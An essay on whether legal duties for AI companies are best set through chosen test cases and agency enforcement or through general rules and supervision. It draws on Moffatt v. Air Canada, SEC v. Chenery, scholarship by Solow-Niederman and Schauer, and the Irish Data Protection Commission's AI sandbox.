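# Test cases as a way of setting early norms for AI conduct

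## What a test case is and how far its result binds

A test case is a legal case that someone brings, chooses or defends mainly to settle a question whose answer will govern many other cases. *Test Case*, a legal encyclopedia entry by Lehman and Phelps, illustrates the idea with an invented law in which Congress makes it a crime to use a mobile phone while driving, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $10,000 fine. Many phone owners would want to challenge the law, and their situations are almost identical. If one of them sues and a court rules on the law, the others don't each have to repeat the argument.

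Artificial intelligence has raised questions of this sort, such as who answers for a chatbot's false statement, or whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act, but the US Congress had passed nothing comparable by May 2026. That month, Jamison and Chelle (2026) argued in *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* that American judges were defining responsible AI use one dispute at a time. Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, collected 500 AI cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions. The largest groups concerned the legal profession (92 cases), intellectual property (56) and government use of AI (49). Assunção concludes that courts and agencies are already setting "de facto rules". That may be so, but the collection includes both court judgments and administrative rulings, and these decisions differ a good deal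 in whom they bind.

### Four ways to make a test case

Strategic litigation means bringing a lawsuit for its effect on later law or conduct, beyond the dispute itself. In its best-known form, a campaign group looks for a claimant whose facts suit its argument, pays for the lawsuit and chooses the court. The term is used loosely, and Systemic Justice's *What makes litigation strategic?* lists "impact", "public interest" and "test case" litigation as overlapping labels. *Strategic litigation in EU law* also counts corporations that resist market regulation and academics who simply want to test the law among those who use the method. The patent applications that named an AI system called DABUS as inventor fit the description too. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit Guideline 6* (2022) describes a more modest use, in which a small group of clients sues first so that their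 lawyers can find out which arguments and remedies work, and what position the other side will take, before anyone commits to a class action.

Regulators make test cases by choosing which companies to pursue. They cannot pursue all that may have broken the law, so they have reason to choose one whose conduct is easy to prove and whose punishment others will notice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition agency, provided a prominent example when it ordered companies to delete AI models.

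An advocacy group can also file a complaint with a regulator, as European privacy groups have done over chatbots. The group chooses the company, the affected user and the legal theory. It then loses much of its control, because the regulator decides how far to investigate and may base its decision on other grounds.

Sometimes the two sides cooperate to get a legal question answered. They agree on the facts, or on a set of sample facts, and ask a court to rule on the law, as a British regulator and a group of insurers did over pandemic losses.

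A test case differs from an ordinary dispute that happens to become famous, even if lawyers later cite the two together. A litigant bringing a test case prepares evidence on the disputed point and asks for a ruling broad enough to be useful. A passenger who wants a refund has no reason to do either, and the decision won't address what the parties left out. Whether a dispute serves as a test case can change after it begins, since a company facing a small claim may refuse to settle because it wants a ruling, or pay the claim because it fears one.

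### Precedent, adjudication and rulemaking

A precedent is an earlier decision that later decision-makers must follow (binding precedent) or may use as a guide (persuasive precedent). In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, whether a precedent is binding depends mostly on the court hierarchy. A trial judge in British Columbia must follow the province's Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court of Canada. The same judge may adopt the reasoning of a judgment from Ontario or London but does not have to. Even when a precedent is binding, later courts must follow only the reasoning that the earlier court needed to reach its result, and may treat its other remarks as comment. They can also "distinguish" the precedent by pointing to a difference in the facts that makes the earlier ruling inapplicable.

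This is why litigants who think long-term care about appeals. Shao, Blum and Cohen, who study strategic litigation using machine-learning theory, note that a common-law case can have far-reaching effects by creating precedent that later courts must follow.

In civil-law countries such as France, Germany and Brazil, a judge starts from a code or statute. Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, and a judgment formally binds only its parties. In practice, lower courts usually follow a settled line of decisions from a supreme court, since a judge who departs from it can expect to be reversed. A few courts, such as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, have formal power to bind others. A test case can still work in these countries, but it more often takes a run of similar decisions to achieve what one appellate judgment does in England.

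Courts and agencies both adjudicate, which means they decide what the law requires of named parties on particular facts. In rulemaking, an agency adopts a general rule for future conduct, usually after public notice and comment. Legislatures also make general rules, by their own procedures.

Suppose a transport regulator wanted airlines to honor what their chatbots tell customers. If it made a rule, it would publish a draft, take comments from airlines, software suppliers and passengers, and set a date from which every carrier had to comply. If it adjudicated, it would charge one airline over a past conversation. That airline would have the right to give evidence and argue its case, and the order would name that airline alone. Its competitors would have no automatic right to take part, and would have to work out whether their own chatbots were different enough to avoid the same result. Many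 US agencies may use either route, within limits.

### Whom each result binds

Commentators often speak of what "a case" established without saying how the case ended. The ending matters a great deal.

| Result | Whom it binds | Who may take notice |
|---|---|---|
| Appellate judgment | The parties; in common-law systems also lower courts in the same hierarchy | Courts elsewhere, legislators, companies |
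| Trial ruling | The parties | Other judges; litigants with similar claims |
| Agency order after a contested proceeding | The named company, subject to court review | The rest of the industry; the agency in later cases |
| Consent order | The company that accepted it | Competitors, as a sign of the agency's views |
| Private settlement | The parties, as a contract | Anyone who learns the terms |
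| Published guidance | Normally nobody | Companies, and judges who find it convincing |

A consent order is an agency order that a company accepts by settlement, normally without admitting fault and without a court ruling on the legal theory. It can bind the company strictly for years without changing the law. A private dispute can also end in a binding order without a ruling on who was right. Under British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012), parties who reach an agreement can ask for a draft order, which becomes a final decision once the tribunal approves it. According to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*, that court enforces these negotiated orders in the same way as the tribunal's own decisions.

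Contested agency orders occasionally reach further than the table shows. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC seek civil penalties from a company that took no part in a case, if the company engaged in a practice it knew the Commission had already found unlawful in a final order. This does not apply to consent orders.

Jamison and Chelle's examples carry unequal weight. They read *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a US employment regulator's suit over hiring software that screened out older applicants, as showing that employers remain responsible for the technology they use, but the case settled, so no judge decided the point. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia trial court rejected a defamation claim over false chatbot output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal trial court let negligence claims over a teenager's suicide go forward but did not find the developer negligent. The *New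 York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI was still open when they wrote.

Trial results influence people outside the case. In large American mass-injury proceedings, judges often begin by trying a few representative claims, known as bellwethers. Lawyers use the verdicts to estimate the value of the remaining claims, though the verdicts do not usually bind the other claimants.

Guidance has the least formal force, but it can become law if a court adopts it. In July 2026 a British industry-led body published the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Six drafters wrote it in consultation with a wider group of experts. Its main finding, as summarised in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, is that English law can already resolve most AI liability disputes without a special statute. Courts don't have to agree, but in *AA v Persons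 Unknown* in 2019, a High Court judge adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of bitcoin as property.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was an ordinary refund dispute before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that handles most civil claims up to C$5,000. Jake Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case on written submissions.

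Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot a question. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a flight out for C$794.98 and, some days later, a flight back for C$845.38. An Air Canada agent had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way.

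Moffatt applied for the reduction on November 17, well within the 90 days, and months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still would not pay. Moffatt claimed C$880.

Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was available through the link. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but the tribunal rejected that defence as unproven because the airline did not supply the relevant pages. Finally, it argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible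 for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission.

That phrase, which made the case famous, is Rivers's paraphrase, but later accounts tend to attribute it to the airline. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article for Canadian lawyers, reports that Air Canada argued the chatbot was a separate entity, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says much the same. Air Canada may have meant something like this, but the tribunal's reasons record only a denial of liability, with no theory of machine personhood.

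Rivers decided the claim under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which Moffatt had not named. He took the test from a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, *Queen v. Cognos*. A claimant has to show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The duty came from the commercial relationship between airline and customer. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and Rivers saw no difference between wrong information from a chatbot and wrong information on a static page. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site over another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the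 last minute at full price.

The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages look C$20 too low. The two fares add up to C$1,640.36, but the reasons give C$1,630.36, and there is another ten-dollar error in the hypothetical cost of the outbound flight. Small-claims proceedings are meant to be quick, and the tribunal did not write this decision as a landmark.

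The order bound the two parties as firmly as a court's would, since Moffatt could file it in the Provincial Court and enforce it there. It does not bind other courts, or even other members of the tribunal. In a condominium dispute, another Civil Resolution Tribunal member described the tribunal's previous decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. British Columbia's statute allows a court to take a claim from the tribunal if the issue is so important that a court should decide it "to establish a precedent", but Moffatt's claim stayed with the tribunal.

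The decision still drew attention in several countries. Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), published two days after the ruling, called it a milestone but also an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed machines. *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (St-Hilaire, 2025) commented on it in a Canadian law review. In England, New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* drew attention to it, and *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) used it as the starting point for advice to South African companies. An American article in Business Law Today acknowledged that it was "not a court decision" but still recommended the lesson.

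A company's lawyer may advise it to check what its chatbot says about refunds even if the ruling that prompted the advice isn't binding. The lawyer only has to think that a local judge would probably find the ruling's reasoning sensible, and checking costs little.

The ruling offers much less on harder questions. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. Nobody brought the software's supplier into the case, so the tribunal did not consider whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a customer it has no contract with. Sookman asked in the same article whether it is still reasonable to rely on an AI system once people know that these systems make things up. A litigant who had planned a test case would have wanted answers to at least some of these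 questions.

A Chinese court has since reached the opposite result on different facts. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the system generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if its answer was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* reports the court's holding that an AI system has no capacity for civil rights and so cannot make a legally recognised promise. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, a law firm's analysis, notes that neither side appealed and describes Chinese courts' approach as fault-based, strict about illegal content and pragmatic about accuracy.

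Both decisions start from the premise that a chatbot is not a legal person. In British Columbia this made the airline responsible for the words on its website, while in Hangzhou it meant that the chatbot's promise had no legal effect. A lawyer could reconcile the two, since Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own policy to a paying customer, but neither court has to make its law consistent with the other's.

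Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the taskforce statement, reports that, more than two years after *Moffatt*, there was no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. It also reports that a company may be liable if it holds out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf.

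## The case for settling AI duties through chosen cases

In the United States, the usual authority for making policy one case at a time is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). A 1935 statute required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, to decide whether a utility holding company's plan to reorganise was "fair and equitable". While the SEC was considering a series of plans from the Federal Water Service Corporation, the company's managers bought its preferred shares on the market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The managers admitted that they wanted to protect their position in the company, but they had not lied or hidden anything, and no rule forbade the purchases. The SEC still insisted that they surrender the shares at cost plus accumulated dividends.

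In 1943 the Supreme Court set the order aside because the SEC had relied on principles from earlier court decisions, and those decisions did not go that far. The SEC then reached the same result by relying instead on its own experience of utility reorganisations, which suggested that managers who buy shares during one have a conflict of interest that can hurt investors even if nobody means any harm. The managers argued that the SEC could ban such purchases only by a general rule for the future. In 1947 the Court disagreed, holding that an agency may announce a new standard in an individual order and apply it to the parties, and that the choice between rule and order is mainly up to the agency.

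The Court gave three reasons for leaving agencies this choice. An agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen. It may have too little experience to turn a tentative view into a "hard and fast rule". Or the problem may vary so much that it is "impossible of capture within the boundaries of a general rule". The SEC also had to give the company an answer, and the Court thought it would be wrong to approve a plan that broke the statute just because nobody had written a rule. The Court also addressed the unfairness of applying a new standard to past purchases. It said that "every case of first impression has a retroactive effect", and that a court should weigh that harm against the harm of defeating the statute's purpose.

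In *Chenery*, the Court allowed agencies to make policy through individual orders, so the decision appeals to people who want to regulate AI case by case. But the Court also said that agencies, which unlike courts can make rules for the future, should fill gaps in a statute by making such rules "as much as possible".

### Defending agency cases and opening them up

Some critics of *Chenery* think it conflicts with the Constitution. Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, defends the decision's central holding, though he finds it quite plausible that rules are often the better tool. He mainly argues that agencies can't avoid making policy when they decide cases. Congress gives an agency a broad standard and a duty to apply it. Administrative law requires the agency to give reasons, and to treat similar cases alike or explain why not. Once the SEC has explained why one share purchase is unfair,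 it has a policy on similar purchases.

A court that wanted to stop this would have to decide how general an agency's reasons may be. Deacon discusses a rare attempt, *First Bancorporation* (1984), in which a federal appeals court set aside a Federal Reserve order about a type of bank account because the Board had not looked closely enough at the particular bank. He points out that if the bank's customers were much like those of other banks, the Board had no more specific reason to give, and the court's approach would encourage it to make one up.

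Deacon also thinks policies made this way are easier to change than regulations, since an agency can depart from them in the next case if it explains why. He would have agencies justify applying a new policy to the company in the current case, and consider milder options, such as an order about future conduct instead of a fine.

Deacon's argument works best where someone asks an agency for a decision, as the utility company did. It works less well for an AI regulator that looks for a suitable defendant, because that regulator could have written a rule first. Deacon accepts that a pattern of enforcement cases is more likely to reflect a choice to avoid rulemaking, but he still thinks judges are poorly placed to review that choice. He may be right, but that gives the regulator no reason to prefer cases.

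Courts also limit what agencies can do through cases. The National Labor Relations Board once used a case to announce that employers must give unions a list of employees' names and addresses before an election, but excused the employer in that case. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), most justices thought the Board had made a rule without following the rulemaking procedure. An agency that spares the first company out of fairness may therefore face the same objection. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court reduced the range of claims that agencies can decide themselves, particularly where they seek civil penalties.

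Phillips (2021), in *A Change of Policy*, makes a more positive case for adjudication, partly on the grounds that rulemaking has become very slow. He cites a government audit of federal workplace-safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010, which found that they took more than seven years on average and that one took 19. An agency that decides cases can make a small change, watch what happens and adjust its policy the next time. People who live near a polluting plant may also attend a hearing about it even if they would never comment on a national rule about chemicals. Phillips even sees some value in uncertainty, since companies that don't know where the agency will draw the line may stay well away from it. The companies may disagree, and some of what they avoid may be harmless.

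A common objection is that outsiders have little say in a case between an agency and one company. Phillips thinks agencies could fix much of this. An agency that expects to make policy in a case could announce the case in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and invite written arguments from anyone. It could also let people with a stake in the outcome join the case. The agency could then answer the important outside arguments in its decision and publicise the result. The Board of Immigration Appeals already posts summaries of its precedential decisions and lets anyone sign up for notices of new ones.

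These reforms would help most in contested cases. If the company settles, the two sides may have agreed on the terms before outsiders hear of them. Part of Phillips's article also concerns *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024.

Phillips accepts that some duties need a rule. He doubts that the SEC could create a quarterly form by prosecuting a company for not filing it, because the company could not have known it had to. By the same logic, a regulator could not use a test case to make AI developers file regular safety reports in a set format.

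### Five premises about AI

The argument for using cases to settle the duties of AI companies depends on five premises:

1. Existing law already applies to AI.
2. Concrete facts produce better-fitted duties than speculation does.
3. Litigation forces out information.
4. Cases can proceed when legislatures are deadlocked.
5. Courts and agencies can correct their errors case by case.

Legal argument can largely settle whether existing law applies. The other premises are largely claims about what happens when people sue or regulators bring charges, so they could turn out to be false.

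*A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Cuéllar, 2019) is the best-known argument that existing law already regulates AI. In this lecture, given while he was a justice of the California Supreme Court, Cuéllar argued that American society regulates AI through the common law, the body of judge-made law on matters such as contracts, property and negligence. He called it "a kind of first-draft regulatory framework" for new technology. Courts ask whether someone took reasonable care, and the answer can change as technology does. In 1982, for example, an Arizona court considered whether a transport company could face punitive damages for failing to use information technology to keep its drivers from working too long.

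Cuéllar also thought that judges could consider effects on society as a whole. It may be reasonable for one firm to rely on automated building-design tools, but if every firm does, people may lose knowledge they need. He accepted that some problems might justify administrative regulation and warned against "common law romanticism".

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has since taken a similar view of English law. But a claimant can lose even when existing law applies. Cuéllar mentions *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which California's highest court refused to treat a former employee's unwanted emails to Intel staff as a trespass. Only court decisions can show whether AI companies owe any particular duty under existing law.

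Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, examined fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about copyright, that were filed in American courts by October 1, 2023. She found them through a litigation database and a search of court records, and left out a British case, an administrative law case and two that had already ended. Her account stops in mid-January 2024, when the suits were still at an early stage, so it can show what kinds of claims people brought and where, but very little about results.

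Like Cuéllar, Solow-Niederman thinks courts are already regulating AI. Their rulings guide later judges, and the threat of liability affects what companies do. She includes copyright, even though Congress wrote the statute, because judges created and still develop fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

She thinks a lawsuit can turn a vague worry into a question someone can answer. In *Silverman v. OpenAI*, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors alleged that OpenAI had used their books to train its models without permission. A court can ask which parts of a book the company copied, whether those parts are expressive, and whether fair use covers the copying, while a public debate might be about whether AI will put writers out of work. The claimant in *A.T. v. OpenAI* described political views and technical advice that he had posted online, which gives a judge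 more specific facts to consider than a general fear about privacy would. Even a failed claim may draw attention to a problem that legislators could address.

But the facts of one case can also mislead. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the complaint put a photograph of footballers next to an AI-generated image with an unnaturally bent leg, merged arms and what looked like a blurred Getty watermark. Solow-Niederman worries that the ugliness of the image could influence a judge's view of the copyright claim, although it may be legally irrelevant. The watermark mattered mainly to a trademark claim, which none of the other suits included. She draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued that judges absorbed in one case may make poor rules for others. To support this premise, the record would have to contain duties that arose from particular facts and also made sense for other products.

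AI companies keep much of their work secret, but a court can order them to disclose information. Solow-Niederman suggests that legislators would have a better idea of what to require if a lawsuit revealed that a company had not tested its training data for a certain bias.

Solow-Niederman's example is not encouraging, because it produced no information. OpenAI tried to move *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Georgia defamation case, from state to federal court. The federal judge ordered it to name the members of the companies in its corporate structure so that he could tell whether he had jurisdiction. OpenAI replied that it could not provide further information and withdrew its request, and the case went back to state court. Solow-Niederman acknowledges this outcome but sees the order as a sign of what courts can demand. A better test is how much regulators and the public have learned from AI cases,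 including those that settled.

Cuéllar pointed out that a court can't judge whether it was reasonable to rely on an AI system without some understanding of how the system works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let a trial judge use a risk score in sentencing although neither the judge nor the defendant could see the method behind it. The court required only a written warning about such scores, and Cuéllar doubted that this allowed any meaningful discussion of the algorithm or its data. He proposed a standard called "relational non-arbitrariness". Its criteria are whether a decision has a defensible basis, whether the system conveys some of the complexity and competing values to its user, and whether the people affected can debate the decision further. Companies that could prove in an audit that their systems met such criteria might receive some credit in a negligence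 case.

Judges must decide valid claims even if Congress has not acted. Solow-Niederman notes that litigation may be the only practical option if Congress can't agree on AI legislation. Cuéllar expected the common law to matter especially if comprehensive statutes "remain on the shelf gathering dust".

A test case needs someone with a valid claim, though. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a court dismissed privacy claims against the software company in 2023 because the claimants had not identified the specific private information at issue. A harm that affects millions of people slightly may not give any of them grounds to sue. It therefore matters which harms courts have ruled on, and whether they ruled sooner than legislatures would have acted.

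Phillips describes an agency that learns from each case, which assumes that the agency will get another case and be willing to change its mind. Solow-Niederman is less sure that this kind of correction happens in the courts. One of her examples is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a copyright suit filed in 2020 over the use of short legal summaries to train a search engine. Ross was not building a generative AI system, but a broad ruling could still influence judges in later cases about training on text from across the internet. Companies might also treat a win for the developer as permission to copy, or respond to a loss by settling other claims or abandoning a product.

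An older example shows how long an early interpretation can last. Section 230 is an American law that protects online services from liability for much of what their users post. Solow-Niederman notes that courts still follow an appeals court's interpretation of it in *Zeran v. America Online*, decided soon after Congress passed the law. Courts can revise a decision, but that doesn't mean they will. Evidence that early AI rulings do get revised would include cases where later courts or agencies narrowed or reversed them, and how long that took.

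### Cases alongside public regulation

Solow-Niederman's sample was also rather uniform. Many of the claimants were established authors and artists or large companies, and most of the suits were in the federal district that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Several had nearly identical complaints, and the courts assigned related suits to the same judges. This uniformity weakens one of the usual arguments for the common law, that many courts can try different answers before one answer prevails.

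Her remedy is more litigation, which she admits is counterintuitive. A larger and more varied set of cases would make each one less decisive, especially if it included suits by people who cannot now afford to sue. She also suggests that the first court to deal with a new technology should rule narrowly, and that judges should think carefully about whether a new rule should apply to past conduct.

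With AI, it may be hard to limit a rule to future conduct. When Solow-Niederman wrote, removing the influence of particular data from a trained model required, in practice, retraining it. A court that told a company to stop using certain books might therefore be requiring it to rebuild a product made before anyone knew the rule.

She concludes that lawsuits and public regulation should complement each other, with court decisions as "the start, but not the end, of a broader collective conversation". A case can expose a problem that needs legislation, and legislation can address collective harms that are hard to bring as private claims. If a few judges in one district are deciding questions that affect everyone, regulators can give other people a chance to discuss them. If companies settle to keep information private, lawmakers can require disclosure.

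Solow-Niederman and Deacon offer only cautious support for test cases. Solow-Niederman thinks courts will go on making AI law whether or not it is a good idea, and Deacon similarly thinks agencies will go on making policy when they decide cases. Both want to make the best of something they regard as unavoidable. A regulator or campaign group that deliberately starts a case has more to justify, because it could have put the same effort into getting a general rule.

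## The case for general rules or supervision instead

When the managers in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* bought their shares, the SEC had not yet written the standard under which they later lost them. Critics call this regulation by enforcement, meaning that a regulator announces a new duty by acting against someone for breaching it. Some of them want legislatures and agencies to write general rules instead. Another alternative is supervision, in which a regulator stays in contact with companies, often before they launch a product, and gets them to change it without a formal ruling.

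### New duties and past conduct

Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, argue that the US Constitution does not let a federal agency create a new standard of conduct in a case and use it to take someone's property. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and Congress cannot give a power it lacks. Congress can pass a law against managers buying shares during a reorganisation, but it cannot try a particular manager and take his shares under a standard it has just invented, so it cannot authorise the SEC to do that either. Agencies have no such power of their own, because due process of law, as Lawson and Postell understand it, requires the government to apply law that already exists.

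A fair hearing does not solve this problem. Lawson and Postell accept that agencies often follow stricter procedures in cases than in rulemaking, but they object that there was no law for the company to break.

This is a claim about what the Constitution originally meant, and Lawson and Postell admit that a litigant who relied on it directly today would be "quixotic at best". The claim covers only cases in which someone loses life, liberty or property. Most agency cases concern claims to government benefits, and Lawson and Postell do not object to those. They also assume, without being confident of it, that Congress can let agencies write rules. They ask today's courts only to presume that a statute does not let an agency make law through cases. They point out that only four justices signed the 1947 *Chenery* opinion. A fifth agreed only with the result, two dissented and two took no part.

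This argument would probably cover an order to delete an AI model, because a model can be valuable property. It would not cover private lawsuits or actions by regulators outside the United States. Even where the argument applies, it depends on telling a new standard from a new application of an old one. If a company promises to delete users' photographs and then keeps them, an agency that punishes it is applying an old rule against deception. If an agency punishes a company for selling a hiring tool without testing it for bias, and no statute or earlier case mentions such tests, the standard looks new. But the agency could reply that it is applying an old rule against unfair practices. If Deacon is right that agencies can't avoid making policy when they decide cases, many cases will be this hard to classify.

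The objection about lack of notice has a practical basis, even without a constitutional theory. A company that knows about a duty in advance can choose its training data accordingly, budget for the cost, or decide not to build the product. If it learns of the duty only from an order against it, it is too late for those choices, and an AI developer may already have spent months training a model that it can't easily correct. The first company to receive such an order also bears the expense of establishing a rule that its competitors learn for free, even if they did the same thing.

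The usual answer, which the Court also gave in *Chenery*, is that somebody has to be first. If nobody were liable until a rule described the exact conduct, the first offender would go unpunished for every new kind of harm. This argument is convincing when a company should have known it was risking other people's safety or money, but less so when most of the industry was openly doing the same thing and the regulator had said nothing, especially if the penalty is severe. American courts already have doctrines against unfair surprise, and Lawson and Postell would have judges rely on principles like these instead of a broad reading of *Chenery*.

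### Schauer's argument about vivid cases

Someone might accept a little unfairness to the first company in return for better rules, but test cases may not produce them. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the article behind Solow-Niederman's worry about judges absorbed in one case, Schauer argues that a judge who can see how a rule affects real people may write a worse one than an official who has to speculate. Supporters of the common law have long thought the opposite.

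His argument starts from the claim that judges make law. When New York's highest court held in 1916 that a consumer could sue a manufacturer for negligence without having a contract with it, it changed the legal position of manufacturers in general. Even a judge who avoids announcing a rule has to give a reason, and a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. American politicians tend to deny in public that judges make law. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, remark on how enthusiastically senators and Supreme Court nominees agree at confirmation hearings that judges make neither law nor policy.

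If later courts take that rule or reason seriously, it will govern many future disputes. To write a good one, a lawmaker has to estimate what those disputes will be like and which rule would give the best results across all of them. A legislator makes this estimate without deciding any particular dispute, but a judge has one in front of her, and Schauer thinks she is likely to treat it as typical even if it isn't.

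He bases this on research into the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who buys insurance a week after a hurricane will overestimate the chance of another one, and people overestimate their risk of getting an illness that a friend has. A judge who has just heard one claimant's story is in much the same position. In a working-paper version of the article, Schauer (2005) adds that having to decide the dispute makes the distortion worse.

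Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Supreme Court justice, said that "great cases like hard cases make bad law", but he thought these were exceptions and considered it a merit of the common law that it decides the case before settling the principle. Schauer suspects that ordinary cases make bad law too, because their facts also impress the judge deciding them.

This could easily happen with AI. A court that wrote a general duty of accuracy with Air Canada's chatbot in mind might not think about a program that people use to write fiction.

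Schauer presents this as a reason to doubt one argument for the common law, and says it does not settle whether judges should make law at all. He also accepts that the problem shrinks as precedents get weaker, so in principle it hardly applies to *Moffatt*. But the companies and lawyers who treat that decision as a guide may be as quick as a judge to assume it is typical.

Legislatures respond to vivid events too. Rachlinski, who replied to Schauer in the same law review, describes adjudication as building law from the ground up and legislation as building it from the top down. But he also mentions a statute Congress passed about a single patient, Theresa Schiavo, whose husband and parents disagreed in 2005 over whether to keep feeding her through a tube. Congress even declared in the statute that it set no precedent for future legislation. Schauer himself says a single event often prompts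 agencies, families and private associations to make a rule. So a regulator who writes a general AI rule the week after a scandal may make the same mistake as a judge.

A regulator has better ways than a judge to avoid giving one vivid event too much weight. It can survey the industry, take comments from people with different experiences, and wait, whereas a judge has to decide the case that the parties bring. A vivid event can also lead to a sensible general rule. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

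Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), finds Schauer's account of the risks very persuasive but thinks his overall view may be too severe, at least for more traditional kinds of common-law decision-making. One reason to agree with her is that judges usually read earlier decisions as well as the case before them, and the losing side's lawyer has every reason to describe situations in which the proposed rule would work badly. A new technology has few earlier decisions, so this protection is weakest in the early cases that campaigners and regulators most want to bring. Psychologists also disagree about how much harm mental shortcuts do, and Schauer cites work by Gary Klein that treats them as a strength of skilled decision-makers.

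Another reply is that a court can decide a case narrowly, settling the dispute before it and leaving as much as possible undecided. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended this practice. It limits the damage if the case turns out to be unusual, but it does not remove the problem, because the judge still has to give a reason. If the reason is that a chatbot is part of the company's website, that reason also applies to every other company with a chatbot on its website. Narrow rulings also disappoint litigants who bring a test case to get broad guidance, but a broader ruling carries more of the risk that Schauer describes.

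General rules have a similar difficulty, because the people who write them must guess what products will look like. At a Dublin conference in May 2026, Trevor Fitzpatrick of the Central Bank of Ireland said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, are hard to fit into the EU's AI Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'* (2026), he said the Act assumes that a system is well defined when a company deploys it and that its risks stay the same afterwards. He also questioned the assumption that a system's provider is easy to tell from its deployer.

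### Supervision in Ireland

A regulator that talks to companies while they are designing a product does not have to guess so far ahead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has worked this way with many of the largest AI companies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company operating across the EU has a lead authority, the data-protection regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. For many American and Chinese technology companies, that country is Ireland.

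In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, an account of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025. The report describes this supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A sandbox lets a company work on a new product in consultation with a regulator. The DPC keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries and aims to influence a product's design before the company starts using anyone's personal data.

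An engagement often begins when a company tells the DPC about a product it wants to launch in the EU, although the DPC may make contact first. The company shares its documents, which can include a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it will use. DPC staff ask questions and make recommendations, and the company decides what to change. After the launch, the DPC monitors the product and may require a report on whether the safeguards work.

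OpenAI went through this process with ChatGPT Agent, a product that can compare flight prices or book a restaurant table for a user. It told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) about its plans in February 2025. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the regulator reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment and asked for a technical demonstration of the safeguards OpenAI had described. It then recommended clearer information for users. OpenAI rewrote a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens and added a warning that users should monitor the agent because of the authority they were giving it. The product launched in the EU in July. The DPC lists changes to what users read but mentions none to what the agent could do.

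LinkedIn changed its plans more. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it planned to train generative AI models on the personal data of its EU members from early November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also improved its measures to exclude data from users under 18, and added filters for sensitive material such as posts in trade union groups. The DPC required a report on these safeguards within five months of the start of training.

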